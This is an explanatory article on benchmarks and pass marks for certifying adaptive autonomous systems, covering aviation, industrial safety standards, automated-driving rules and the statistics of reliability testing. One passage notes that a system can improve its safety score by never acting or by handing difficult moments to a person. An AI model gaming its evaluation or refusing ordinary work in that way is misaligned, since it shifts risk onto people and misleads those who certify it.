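# Benchmarks and test conditions for certifying adaptive autonomous systems

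## What certification asks of a system that adapts

Certification is a formal decision, by a regulator or a body the regulator accepts, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. The practice grew up around machines whose behaviour engineers settle at the design stage. Autonomous systems are harder to certify because they choose actions without a person directing each one. Adaptive systems are harder still because their decisions change in response to experience or changed conditions. For example, a drone might fly differently when the wind rises, or an insulin pump might adjust its doses to the patient wearing it. Before people rely on such a system, someone has to decide what tests it must pass, and how long a pass remains good evidence once the system or its surroundings have changed.

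### What a certificate asserts

Aviation has unusually explicit rules about who does what. In the United States the basic document is the type certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues for a design rather than for a single machine. Any "interested person" may apply, under a rule reprinted in training material from ARSA (2024), the trade association of aircraft repair stations. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, must show that the design meets the requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of type certificate* section requires it to submit the design with the test reports and computations that show this. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also requires the applicant to tell the FAA how it showed compliance and to provide a statement certifying that it has complied. The agency's staff and the outside specialists it designates examine this material.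 The Administrator, who heads the agency, makes the decision and must find that both the design and the product meet the standards.

When a design does not meet a standard, the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, allows for other factors that provide an equivalent level of safety, if the Administrator agrees.

A further certificate, the airworthiness certificate, links an individual aircraft to the approved design. Under the U.S. Code, the Administrator issues it on finding that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. Conformity is important because only a few airliners of each design go through the whole test programme, and their results apply to the others because all of them are the same in every respect that matters.

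An authority that issues a certificate commits itself to a fairly narrow claim, that the evidence shows this system meets the requirements in this use and under these conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) uses much the same elements in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It describes assurance of an AI-based system as evidence that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The questions it suggests putting to an applicant include what the system should not be used for.

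Someone also has to be responsible if the statement turns out to be wrong. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, its plan for bringing AI into aircraft, holds the system designer and AI developer responsible for meeting the requirements, "not the AI itself". When a machine takes over a decision from a pilot, responsibility shifts towards the people who built the machine.

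### A benchmark with a pass mark

A benchmark is a defined set of test conditions with a scoring rule. Leaderboards use benchmarks only to rank AI models. In certification, a benchmark also has a pass mark, the measured value that a system must reach with a required degree of statistical confidence. The result determines whether the system may go into service.

Suppose three delivery drones each attempt 1,000 landings on a marked pad, and succeed 990, 985 and 970 times. A leaderboard would rank the first drone highest. If the pass mark for certification is 999, all three fail. If it is 960 and the authority accepts the raw count, all three pass, and their ranking doesn't affect the result.

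A score also has to be read more carefully when more depends on it. A drone that fails 10 of 1,000 test landings has a measured failure rate of 1 per cent, but a drone with a true rate of about 1.7 per cent would do that well or better about one time in twenty by luck. That matters little on a leaderboard, but in certification it could allow a drone to fly over people's gardens when it fails nearly twice as often as it did in testing. A pass mark therefore needs a confidence level attached, which is also why test campaigns can become very large.

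An average can also hide failures in rare conditions. Suppose twenty of the 1,000 landings took place on a wet pad, and all ten of the winning drone's failures were among those twenty. The drone still scores 99 per cent overall, even though it fails half the time on wet pads. EASA's list of questions for applicants accordingly includes whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. An overall score cannot show this, and it means little until someone has declared which conditions the drone must handle.

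### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the declared range of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For a delivery drone, it might be suburban streets in daylight, with wind below ten metres per second, no ice and a continuous wireless connection.

The place matters as much as the weather. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone that may fly only while it is connected to a wireless network. If it loses the connection, it must land where it is, and it could hit a delivery robot moving on the ground. In a suburb, the signal is good and forced landings are rare. In a city, concrete and steel reinforcement weaken the signal, so the same drone has to land more often and the hazard grows.

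Suppose, using invented numbers, that a delivery consists of fifty short legs and that the drone loses its connection on each leg with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one forced landing is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^50. If *p* is one in a thousand, as it might be in the suburb, that chance is about 5 per cent. If *p* is one in fifty, it is about 64 per cent. A certificate that specified the drone but not the place would apply equally to both cases.

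Bakirtzis and colleagues therefore treat permission as a set of pairs, each joining a use to a context, and either can change. In one variant of their city example, the drone lands only on building roofs set aside for landing, so it never meets the robot. This makes the permitted use safer without changing the drone or the city.

Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the American regulations for drones flying beyond the operator's line of sight were still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

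### Four things people call adaptive

So far the drone has stayed the same while its surroundings varied. The word "adaptive" covers this case as well as cases in which the drone itself changes. For certification, the useful question in each case is whether the drone in use is still the same as the one that was tested.

A policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, and in a drone with a frozen policy, that rule never changes. The drone leans into a gust and lands when it loses signal, so its flights vary with conditions. But given the same readings, it will respond in the same way, or with the same probabilities if the designers built in some randomness. The system in use is therefore the one that was tested, and an inspector can confirm this by comparing the software on board with the approved copy.

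A drone can also adjust itself within a single delivery. It takes off with a parcel of unknown weight, estimates the weight from how hard the motors are working, and stores the estimate. When it meets a gust two minutes later, it responds as a heavily laden drone should, rather than as an empty one would. It clears the memory after landing. A system built on a large language model does something similar when earlier text in a conversation alters its later answers. The inspector will still find that the software is identical to the tested version, but this no longer shows that the drone will behave as it did in testing, because its behaviour now depends on both the software and the contents of the memory. The test results apply only as far as the tests covered the memories the drone can form. Testers therefore have to try sequences of events, such as a bad weight estimate at take-off followed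 by a gust near the end of the delivery. If the drone keeps its memory from one delivery to the next, it becomes more and more like a drone that learns.

In a different arrangement, the manufacturer collects recordings from its fleet, trains a new version of the software at its own premises, and sends that version to every drone. The update replaces the version that was tested, but the new one is also fixed, so the company can test it before release. How much of the old evidence carries over depends on the approval rules for the change in question.

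Finally, the drone may learn in operation, changing its own parameters after each landing. After the first delivery, it no longer matches the version that was tested. Drones in the same fleet also diverge, because one on a windy coast learns different things from one in a sheltered valley. A fleet of 500 drones, each making twenty deliveries a day, would produce 10,000 new versions daily. It is hard to see how the current American system of conformity could handle this, because an aircraft that keeps changing its own controls keeps moving away from the design on its type certificate, unless the certificate also covers the learning process.

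### The FAA's line between learned and learning AI

The FAA groups these cases into two categories, learned AI and learning AI. Learned AI does not change during operation. Its developers train it beforehand, and the trained version goes through safety assurance before it enters service. Learning AI can change during operation because the learning mechanism is part of the onboard system. The drone with a frozen policy is learned AI. So is the drone whose manufacturer retrains it and reissues the software, since the FAA requires safety assurance for each new version. The agency acknowledges that this requirement limits how often a company can update.

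The FAA treats learning AI separately because "it is not possible to qualify each version" of a system that learns on board, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. The agency sees two ways to do this, building safety assurance into the operating environment or making it part of the learning process, and regards both as research topics. A system may adapt in a way that degrades its performance, or learn something that is inaccurate or that holds only in the unusual circumstances where it was learned. The agency thinks new regulations may be necessary, for instance for active monitoring or recurring certification. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning also rules out relying on traditional design assurance for systems that continuously improve during their operating life.

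The drone that remembers its parcel's weight is hard to classify. Its algorithm is fixed, so it is learned AI under the FAA's main definition. But in a footnote the FAA describes learning AI as an algorithm that "adapts in the operational environment", and the drone arguably does that too. It is probably more sensible to treat the drone as learned AI so long as its memory is short-lived and stays within limits that the testers have explored. The FAA does not say this explicitly, and a manufacturer with a long-memory design would want the question settled early.

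Version I of the roadmap was signed in July 2024. The FAA plans to update it periodically, but no later version appears to have come out as of December 2026. The agency expected in Version I that harmonised methods for highly safety-critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years, and that work on learning AI would probably remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

EASA takes nearly the same position but is blunter about what it rules out. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the agency's November 2025 rule proposal, quotes EASA as not permitting continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Systems are to learn offline and be updated through controlled, documented changes. These rules are still a proposal. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency had yet to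 publish its responses to comments, and that a second proposal, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was to follow.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning, a training method in which, as EASA explains it, a system practises in an environment and receives positive or negative rewards for the effects of its actions. A drone trained this way can practise a million landings in a simulator and stop learning before it enters service. The extension therefore does not in itself cover drones that keep learning in service.

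### From past behaviour to future behaviour

Even for a frozen system, a test is a sample of what the system did, and a certificate is a statement about what it will do. It helps to write out what lies between the two. Let *F*(*s*, *c*) be the long-run share of deliveries on which system *s* fails under a mix of conditions *c*. Call the system that took the test *s*₀, the system flying a year later *s*₁, and the failure rate measured in the test *m*. The authority knows *m* and wants to know *F*(*s*₁, use). The gap between them is:

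*F*(*s*₁, use) − *m* = [*F*(*s*₁, use) − *F*(*s*₀, use)] + [*F*(*s*₀, use) − *F*(*s*₀, test)] + [*F*(*s*₀, test) − *m*]

The last bracket is sampling error, which shrinks with more trials. The middle bracket is the mismatch between test conditions and those in service. More trials of the same kind don't reduce it; testers need better-chosen conditions, including the sequences of events that fill a drone's memory. The first bracket is the change in the system itself. It is zero for a frozen drone, but for one that learns in operation it could be almost any size, in either direction. No number of flights with *s*₀ will measure it, because *s*₁ does not exist yet.

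Engineers have always had to infer future performance from a sample. The FAA points out that conventional aviation assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design. Engineers can load one wing until it breaks and apply the result to every wing of the same design, because they understand how the metal behaves. A trained neural network also has a fixed design, but that kind of explanation is largely missing. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. A drone that learns in operation adds a further difficulty, because its design keeps changing after certification in ways that depend on the weather, streets and parcels it encounters.

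## How a safety goal becomes a pass mark

The landing test results for the three delivery drones depended on whether the authority set the pass mark at 960 or 999. Either number needs a justification, but the safety goal is often no more exact than "acceptably safe". Aviation derives a figure from such a goal through a fixed series of steps. Process plants and road vehicles use other methods, and the resulting marks mislead people in different ways.

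### Aviation's chain

Engineers begin with a function of the aircraft, such as automatic landing, and list the ways it can fail. It might switch off, with or without a warning, or keep steering towards a point beside the runway. They can write much of this list without understanding the software. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes, gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. This approach only partly helps with neural networks, because the FAA's AI roadmap warns that a learned system's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable.

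The engineers then classify each failure by the severity of its effects. Each class has a tolerable average probability per flight hour and a design assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must work.

| Class | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
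| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

If automatic landing switches off high above the runway and warns the crew, they can land by hand, and the failure might count as minor. An undetected steering error just above the ground would be catastrophic. One function can therefore have several pass marks, and the strictest usually determines the design.

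The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10 per cent of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That left one in 10 million for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against this total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

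10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The derivation is rough, but the FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed with it and the rest of the method have had an acceptable safety record.

If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6 per cent chance of ever occurring in that fleet. If 100 conditions were all at the limit, the fleet could expect about six accidents. The FAA stresses that these values are not its accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

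The rules also prohibit any single failure from being catastrophic, with very narrow exceptions, so a catastrophe should require at least two failures to coincide. In the FAA's example, a hidden fault is present with a probability of one in 1,000 and the remaining component fails about once in a million hours, so the combination occurs about once in a billion hours. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and two copies of the same neural network processing the same runway glare would probably make the same mistake.

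### Why software gets a level

Worn bearings fail at random moments, so engineers can estimate a failure rate by counting failures. A software error, by contrast, is present from the day someone writes it and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. Suppose a navigation program miscalculates every time an aircraft crosses the 180th meridian, and at no other time. Its failure rate would depend mostly on how often the airline's routes cross that meridian.

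Aviation therefore applies the probability to the aircraft function and assigns the software a level. The FAA explains that engineers traditionally found design errors by exhaustive testing, but that this may be impossible or impractical for complex systems. Instead, the severity of a failure determines how rigorous the development process must be. Level A requires the most rigorous process, but it is not a measured rate of one failure in a billion hours, and it is a mistake to use it as one in a calculation.

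The levels also depend on the kind of aircraft. The FAA's roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate for systems that could lead to loss of control of a small uncrewed aircraft. On an airliner, a failure that causes loss of control would ordinarily call for level A. This difference reflects what the agency calls the safety continuum, the idea that society expects the most safety from scheduled passenger flights and accepts more risk from experimental flights and drones.

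Neural networks make the separation between functions and software harder to maintain, because they do have measurable error rates. Suppose the network that finds the landing pad is wrong on one image in 10,000, and the drone comes down in the wrong place only after five wrong images in a row. The chance that a given five images in a row are all wrong would be 10⁻²⁰ if the errors were independent, but it could be close to 10⁻⁴ if a patch of glare spoils all five. An engineer can't determine from the measured rate alone which figure to use, or what will happen when the light changes.

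### Failures per hour and per demand

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, uses a different scale, with four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The levels apply to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the actuator. As in aviation, the standard sets requirements for how software developers work, because a count of random failures would miss design errors in the software.

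| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand column applies to functions needed no more than once a year, such as closing an emergency valve that may have stood open for years. The per-hour column applies to functions that run continuously or are needed more often.

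Using the wrong column can make a system look much better than it is. If one in 1,000 forced landings goes dangerously wrong for the drone that must land when it loses its wireless connection, the drone meets SIL 2 in the per-demand column. But in the suburban example, a drone making twenty deliveries a day has about one forced landing a day, so it would fail dangerously about once in 1,000 days. That is about four failures in 100,000 hours, even counting hours on the ground, which is too many for even the lowest per-hour band. In the city, the same drone would have nearly thirteen forced landings a day and fail dangerously about every 79 days.

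### A human driver as the mark

Regulators of automated driving have mostly chosen to compare the car with a human driver. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and provides two mathematical models of a driver for three types of event. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models identify the situations in which an automated car should be able to avoid an accident. The car should avoid any crash that the model driver would have avoided.

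*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the model that the regulation calls Performance model 1. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Deceleration reaches 7.6 metres per second squared after a further 0.6 seconds.

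These details can determine whether an automated car passes. Suppose another car starts to cut in 20 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second more slowly. During the 1.15 seconds before the model driver brakes, the gap shrinks to 8.5 metres. The model driver needs about 9.5 metres to lose the extra speed, so it crashes, and the crash counts as unpreventable. With a reaction time of one second, the gap would be 10 metres and the model driver would avoid the crash, so an automated car that crashed there would fail. The regulation gives no source or rationale for its parameter values, although a Japanese industry document provides some background.

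Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In simulation, they replaced each driver's evasive braking with a model's. One model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases. The other braked substantially earlier, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The comparison is hard for any model because near-crashes are by definition cases in which the human driver avoided a crash. Even so, the three crashes are troubling, because an automated car could match its benchmark and still hit something that an ordinary volunteer had avoided.

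Other ways of defining the driver also have problems. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and rate their driving, and researchers use the ratings to derive acceptable ranges. Researchers would have to scale this up significantly to cover Europe's different driving cultures. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes learning a reference driver from large-scale recordings of human driving. Such a model should be more realistic, but the recordings include people's bad habits, so someone would still have to decide which driving counts as competent.

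In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two legal texts, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet final. Its six-month waiting period cannot end before late January 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

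The rules don't define the competent driver numerically. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. In May, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, whether through a reference driver or through rules of behaviour, according to an entry for *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's companion to the rules. A further proposal for the guidance adds that no single approach is presumed better.

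### Measures for a system that adapts

All these marks concern how often something goes wrong. For an adaptive system, the timing of failures and what the system gives up to avoid them also matter. The following five measures cover most of this, but none has a standard pass mark across industries.

*Safety violations while adapting.* Suppose conditions change *K* times during a test, and testers count the violations *N* in a window of fixed length *W* after each change. A violation might be coming within two metres of a person. The rate is:

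*V* = *N* ÷ (*K* × *W*)

The window for counting violations should be the same length for every system. If testers stopped counting when each system recovered, a drone with four violations in a forty-minute recovery would have the same violation rate as one with a single violation in a ten-minute recovery.

*Time to recover.* Let *q*₀ be the performance before a change and *q*(*u*) the performance at time *u* after it. The recovery time is the earliest moment from which performance stays within a margin *ε* of its old level for a holding period *h*:

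*T* = min{*t* : *q*(*u*) ≥ (1 − *ε*)*q*₀ for all *u* from *t* to *t* + *h*}

Without the holding period, a drone swinging back and forth would count as recovered each time it passed through the right position. The average of *T* is a poor pass mark because the drone may never recover in some runs. A limit on *T* that 95 per cent of runs must meet can be applied to every run, whether the drone recovers quickly or not at all.

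*Worst-case performance.* For a set *C* of separate conditions, this is the highest failure rate in any of them:

*F*ₘₐₓ = max over *c* in *C* of *F*(*s*, *c*)

Scoring a system by its worst condition would expose a drone that fails on wet pads, but the score depends heavily on which conditions the testers include. Leaving out icy weather can raise the score but cannot lower it. With few trials in each condition, the worst measured result will also tend to be worse than the true one, because some results will be low by chance.

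*Performance lost on old tasks.* A system that learns to land in crosswinds may become worse at landing in still air. If *s*₀ is the system before learning and *s*₁ the system afterwards, the largest loss over a set of old tasks *j* is:

*L* = max over *j* of [*F*(*s*₁, *j*) − *F*(*s*₀, *j*)]

A positive *L* means that the system has become worse at something. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) wrote that a continuously learning system was unlikely to keep the performance and limitations it had when first certified. *L* measures part of this change, but only on the old tasks that testers repeat.

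*Unnecessary stops and handovers.* If reviewers judge that *N*ᵤ of the stops and handovers in *H* hours of operation were unnecessary, the rate is:

*U* = *N*ᵤ ÷ *H*

A drone that never takes off has no violations, so a safety mark without a limit on *U* rewards overly cautious designs. Unnecessary interventions can also be dangerous, as when a car brakes hard for a shadow and is hit from behind. The FAA therefore asks applicants to assess nuisance alerts as well as missed ones. A system may also improve its own score by handing difficult moments to a person, but this shifts the risk to human error, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error.

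### A better average that fails

Suppose two drones, A and B, both adapt to their parcel's weight within a single delivery. Drone A adjusts quickly and B cautiously. When A misjudges the weight at take-off and then meets a gust, it overcorrects. The figures below are invented and assume enough trials to make sampling error negligible.

| Condition | Share of deliveries | A: failures per 10,000 | B: failures per 10,000 |
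|---|---|---|---|
| Steady air | 90% | 3 | 9 |
| Gusts, light parcel | 8% | 10 | 12 |
| Gusts, heavy parcel | 2% | 150 | 25 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 6.5 | 9.6 |

A has about a third fewer failures than B. Suppose the certification mark has several parts and a drone must meet all of them.

| Measure | Mark | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per 10,000 deliveries | At most 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
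| Failures per 10,000 in the worst condition | At most 30 | 150 | 25 |
| Violations per 1,000 minutes, counting the first minute after each gust | At most 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Time by which 95% of runs recover | At most 20 s | 45 s | 14 s |
| Unnecessary landings per 1,000 flying hours | At most 20 | 2 | 12 |

Drone A fails three of the mark's five parts, and Drone B passes all five. Neither drone keeps anything from one delivery to the next, so there is no loss on old tasks to measure.

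Over a million deliveries in these conditions, B would fail about 306 more times than A. The authority's decision to reject A still makes sense if a failure in a gust means a heavy parcel falling into a street, while a failure in steady air usually means a missed pad and a second attempt. It also makes sense if the weather is uncertain, because B has the better average once heavy parcels in gusts exceed about 4 per cent of deliveries, assuming the share of light parcels in gusts is unchanged. If all failures were equally harmful and the mix of conditions were certain not to change, A would be the better choice, and the worst-case limit would be hard to defend.

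### Who sets the threshold, and against what

In aviation, the authority publishes the tolerable probabilities, although the FAA's guidance is voluntary and applicants may propose other ways of showing compliance. Under IEC 61508, the people responsible for a plant usually derive the level from their own risk analysis, using a tolerable risk set by regulators or company policy. The UN's driving rules leave much of the interpretation to the manufacturer. The more say the applicant has in choosing the pass mark, the more closely the authority needs to examine that choice, because a lenient reference driver can raise a vehicle's score as much as better brakes would.

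*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the justifications for a pass mark in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in cars even when nothing has broken. A company may reduce risk as far as is reasonable, keep it small compared with the natural death rate, show that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or match the safety of an existing system. These justifications can produce quite different pass marks for the same car.

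The standard's example for automatic emergency braking requires unintended braking to be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If people drive 500 billion kilometres a year and have 250,000 such collisions (again, invented figures), the benchmark is one unintended braking per 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of two would raise the required distance to 4 million. As Betschinske and colleagues point out, the comparison is strict because many unintended brakings cause no collision. It is also lenient, because the benchmark counts every rear-end collision caused by human drivers, including those the system could not prevent. If the system could prevent only 40 per cent of them, and only those were counted, the benchmark before any safety factor would be one per 5 million kilometres.

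The main argument for human-relative marks is that waiting for a safer system can lead to avoidable deaths. If human drivers cause 100 deaths a year on certain roads and an automated fleet would cause 60, waiting for a fleet that causes 10 means 40 more deaths for each year of delay. An absolute mark may not reflect this because it doesn't depend on the safety of what the new system replaces.

However, the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver could be less safe after switching to a machine that beats that average. Unlike a human error, a single software fault can also affect every car in a fleet on the same day. Drivers also crash less as ordinary cars get better emergency braking, so a system that passed the human benchmark five years ago might fail it now. An absolute limit stays where the authority set it, and engineers can divide it among components,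 as the Concorde regulators did.

It seems sensible to use a human comparison for total harm and absolute limits for failures that could hurt many people at once or that are concentrated in one condition. The draft UN rules contain a version of both. Their central principle, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver. For a delivery drone, it is unclear whether the human comparison should be a person flying the same drone by remote control or the van driver whose job the drone takes over. Replacing vans with drones would also shift risk from people on the road to people in their gardens, including some who never ordered a delivery.

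## How much testing a pass mark requires

Suppose an authority sets the pass mark at 999 successful landings in 1,000. A delivery drone that fails on average once in 1,000 landings would complete 1,000 test landings without a failure about 37 per cent of the time. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, testers need 2,995 landings, all of them successful.

### The zero-failure rule

Let *p* be the highest failure probability the authority will accept in a single test. A system that fails with probability *p* passes one test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and a worse system is less likely to manage it. For confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p*, testers need an *n* large enough that:

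(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p* at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99 per cent. A mark of one failure in 10,000 demands requires 29,956 tests without a failure at 95 per cent and 46,050 at 99 per cent. When the mark is a failure rate per hour, *n* counts hours instead of tests. Aviation's mark of one failure in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure at 95 per cent, or about 342,000 years of operation.

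A campaign that allows failures needs more tests. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, it needs about 47,400 tests if it allows one failure and about 63,000 if it allows two. Testers have to set the number of allowed failures in advance, because otherwise they could extend a failed campaign until the result looked acceptable.

The shortest campaign would also reject many good systems. A drone whose true failure probability is half the limit would get through 29,956 tests without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. Even one whose failure probability is a tenth of the limit would fail the campaign about one time in four.

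### The distance a car would have to drive

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to that figure. Automated cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the 50 per cent confidence that carmakers sometimes use for components, the distance falls to about 64 million miles.

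Less serious events are much easier to test for because they are more common. The same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months. For reported crashes, it would need 1.6 million miles without a crash. The test gets longer as human drivers get safer. In 1994, when the human rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, 173 million miles without a death would have been enough.

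The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. Showing a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion.

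A larger fleet shortens the test but does not reduce the distance required. Three thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. However, a company would normally have that many cars on the road only after an authority had approved them for service, so most of the evidence would come after the decision it was supposed to inform.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

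In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways to estimate failure rates without waiting for failures, and concluded that they all still required an impractical amount of testing.

Their example was a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets that limit has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

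Programs usually fail less often as programmers remove bugs, so engineers might instead use a reliability growth model to extrapolate that improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. According to the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain after the common ones are fixed rarely cause failures.

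Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns from testing a military-style command and control system. After the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure the system had achieved. After the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. In the best-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of a program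 on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Testers could measure coincident failures directly, but in an ultra-reliable system these would be as rare as the system failures they were trying to avoid counting.

Prior knowledge helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who begins with no useful belief about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The observer's probability that it will survive another *t* hours is:

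*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. Establishing an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires observing a billion first. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they almost believed it before testing.

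Some of these systems may well meet the one-in-a-billion target, but nobody could know that from tests alone before they entered service. The testing time required also depends heavily on how often the system receives an input. Butler and Finelli found that if testing an input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, whereas one that receives a single input a day needs about 16 months. They thought the low-rate case was of little use for flight control, but it matters a great deal for equipment that acts only in emergencies.

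### Reactor protection software

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when measurements such as pressure or temperature move outside safe limits. Real emergencies are rare, so testers can feed the system's computers many years' worth of simulated ones in a few months. If each test takes five minutes, one test rig can run 50,000 in about 174 days.

Britain took up this approach with Sizewell B, a nuclear power station whose primary protection system runs on software. In October 1991 the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to its operation until the owner had made an acceptable safety case, according to *Sizewell B*, an entry in the UK parliamentary record. The inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production and independent assessment as well as comprehensive testing. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described a programme for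 the second half of 1992 that would use a representative set of the equipment and a purpose-built test harness.

Sizewell B's protection had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The inspectorate's draft guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. With software at that limit, separate equipment would have to make failure another 1,000 times less likely, and its failures would have to be independent of the software's.

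In its guidance for inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still treats a failure probability of one in 10,000 as the lowest that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. It says that claim needs about 46,000 tests without a failure, which is the number the zero-failure rule gives at 99 per cent confidence. The operator must also show that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent specialists have examined the finished product.

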